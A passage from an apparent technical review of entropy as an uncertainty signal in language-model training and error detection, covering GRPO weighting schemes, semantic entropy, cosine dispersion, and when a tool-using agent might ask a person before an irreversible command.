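Models that had already been trained to follow instructions gained little. Their starting entropy was lower. One started at 0.377 nats, compared with 0.812 for its base model. The researchers also averaged the weights of these two models in different proportions. A mixture with 15% of the instruction-trained weights had an entropy of 0.489 nats and improved, while one with 20% had 0.436 nats and barely improved. The researchers conclude that the starting entropy determines whether the method works. But mixing the weights also changes other abilities, including how well the model already follows the required format.

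### Linking entropy to correctness

*Know What You Know* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still scores answers against an answer key, but uses entropy to adjust how much the model learns from each one. It divides answers into four cases, according to whether the answer is right and whether the model was certain. GRPO treats right answers alike whether or not the model was certain, and does the same for wrong answers.

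The method estimates an answer's entropy from the average negative log-probability of its tokens. It then multiplies the answer's advantage by a weight equal to the group's average entropy divided by the answer's entropy. The weight is always at least 1 for right answers and at most 1 for wrong answers.

Suppose a group has two right answers and two wrong ones. In each pair, one answer has an entropy of 0.2 nats and the other has 0.6, so the group's average is 0.4 nats.

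| Answer | Entropy (nats) | GRPO advantage | Weight | Adjusted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confident | 0.2 | +1 | 2 | +2 |
| Right, uncertain | 0.6 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| Wrong, confident | 0.2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong, uncertain | 0.6 | −1 | 0.67 | −0.67 |

The method penalizes confident mistakes more than uncertain ones, but no more than GRPO does. If every answer in a group is wrong, it gives each a base advantage of −1 before weighting, so that the model still learns from the hardest problems.

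Zhao and colleagues report that their method outperforms GRPO and other strong methods on reasoning. This result supports using their weights in training, but it doesn't show that entropy detects errors better afterward. The strongest reinforcement in the table goes to correct answers that already had low entropy. This should lower entropy further on problems the model has mastered, which would help distinguish them from problems it hasn't. But it could also make the model more certain in general, including on similar problems it gets wrong.

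### Semantic entropy in training and in error detection

*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses semantic entropy to find made-up answers. The idea is that these tend to vary between samples, while known facts stay the same. Other researchers have since used semantic entropy in training, for instance by giving less weight to questions on which a model's answers disagree. Zhang and colleagues criticise only its use in training.

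One objection to semantic entropy is that it ignores rewards. Suppose a model writes eight answers to each of two maths questions. On the first question, it answers 12 four times and 13 four times, and both are wrong. On the second, it gives the right answer four times and the same wrong answer four times. The semantic entropy is 0.69 nats for both. Under GRPO, the first question provides no training signal because all the rewards are equal, while the second gives advantages of +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. A method that gives high-entropy questions less weight would weaken the useful signal from the second question.

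A semantic entropy of 0.69 nats is an appropriate warning of errors for both questions, since all the answers to one are wrong and half the answers to the other are wrong. Semantic entropy can therefore work for detecting errors and still be a poor guide to what a model should learn from. Its main weakness as a detector is that it misses consistent mistakes, since the entropy is zero for the model that always answers Sydney.

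Zhang and colleagues also object that semantic entropy ignores how different the answers are. A small slip in a correct argument and a completely mistaken approach count equally as different meanings, although training on them moves the model's weights in different directions. One of their alternatives, cosine dispersion, turns each answer into a vector and averages the distances between all pairs. If the answers divide evenly between two meanings, cosine dispersion is 0.05 when the meanings are 0.1 apart and 0.4 when they are 0.8 apart, while semantic entropy is 0.69 nats in both cases. On two sets of questions about long documents, their distance measures followed the variance of the training updates more closely than the entropy measures did.

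### When a tool-using agent should ask a person

Some language models use tools to search the web, send emails or change files. Such an agent could stop and ask a person before an important command if it is uncertain. The entropy of the command's tokens is easy to calculate, but it can leave out most of the agent's uncertainty, because the agent writes its reasoning first and the command depends on that reasoning.

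Suppose an agent has to delete an old backup and doesn't know which of two folders it is in. Its reasoning concludes half the time that the backup is in folder A and half the time that it is in folder B. Once the agent has written a conclusion, its command names the matching folder with probability 0.99, so the entropy at the folder's name is only 0.06 nats. If the agent instead writes its reasoning from scratch many times, without running the command, it chooses the two folders equally often, and the entropy of its choices is 0.69 nats. If each line of reasoning is treated as a member of an ensemble of policies, token entropy at the command measures the members' average entropy but not how much they disagree with each other.

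Repeated sampling captures that disagreement, but eight samples take about eight times the computation. Having the model state its confidence adds only a few tokens, but the results above suggest that this needs special training and may still do a poor job of separating wrong answers from right ones. A probe is a small classifier that predicts mistakes from the model's internal activations. It can use information that the token probabilities don't reflect, but it needs labelled examples of past mistakes, and new mistakes may not resemble them.

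There is little evidence on entropy triggers in such agents. Jin and colleagues cite two works that use entropy to decide when an agent should seek guidance or sample further. *ExpSeek*, which gives guidance to web-searching agents, found higher entropy on wrong steps, but the entropy values for right and wrong steps overlapped heavily. Neither result shows that agents using entropy would choose better moments to ask a person than agents using the other three signals, given the same number of questions. A fair comparison would also have to account for how serious each mistake is.

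All four signals can also fail on the same mistake. If the agent has misunderstood the request and every line of reasoning leads to the wrong folder, repeated samples will give the same answer, its stated confidence will probably be high, and a probe will help only if it was trained on similar errors. A rule requiring a person's approval before any irreversible deletion would catch this mistake, because it depends on the command and not on the model's certainty.
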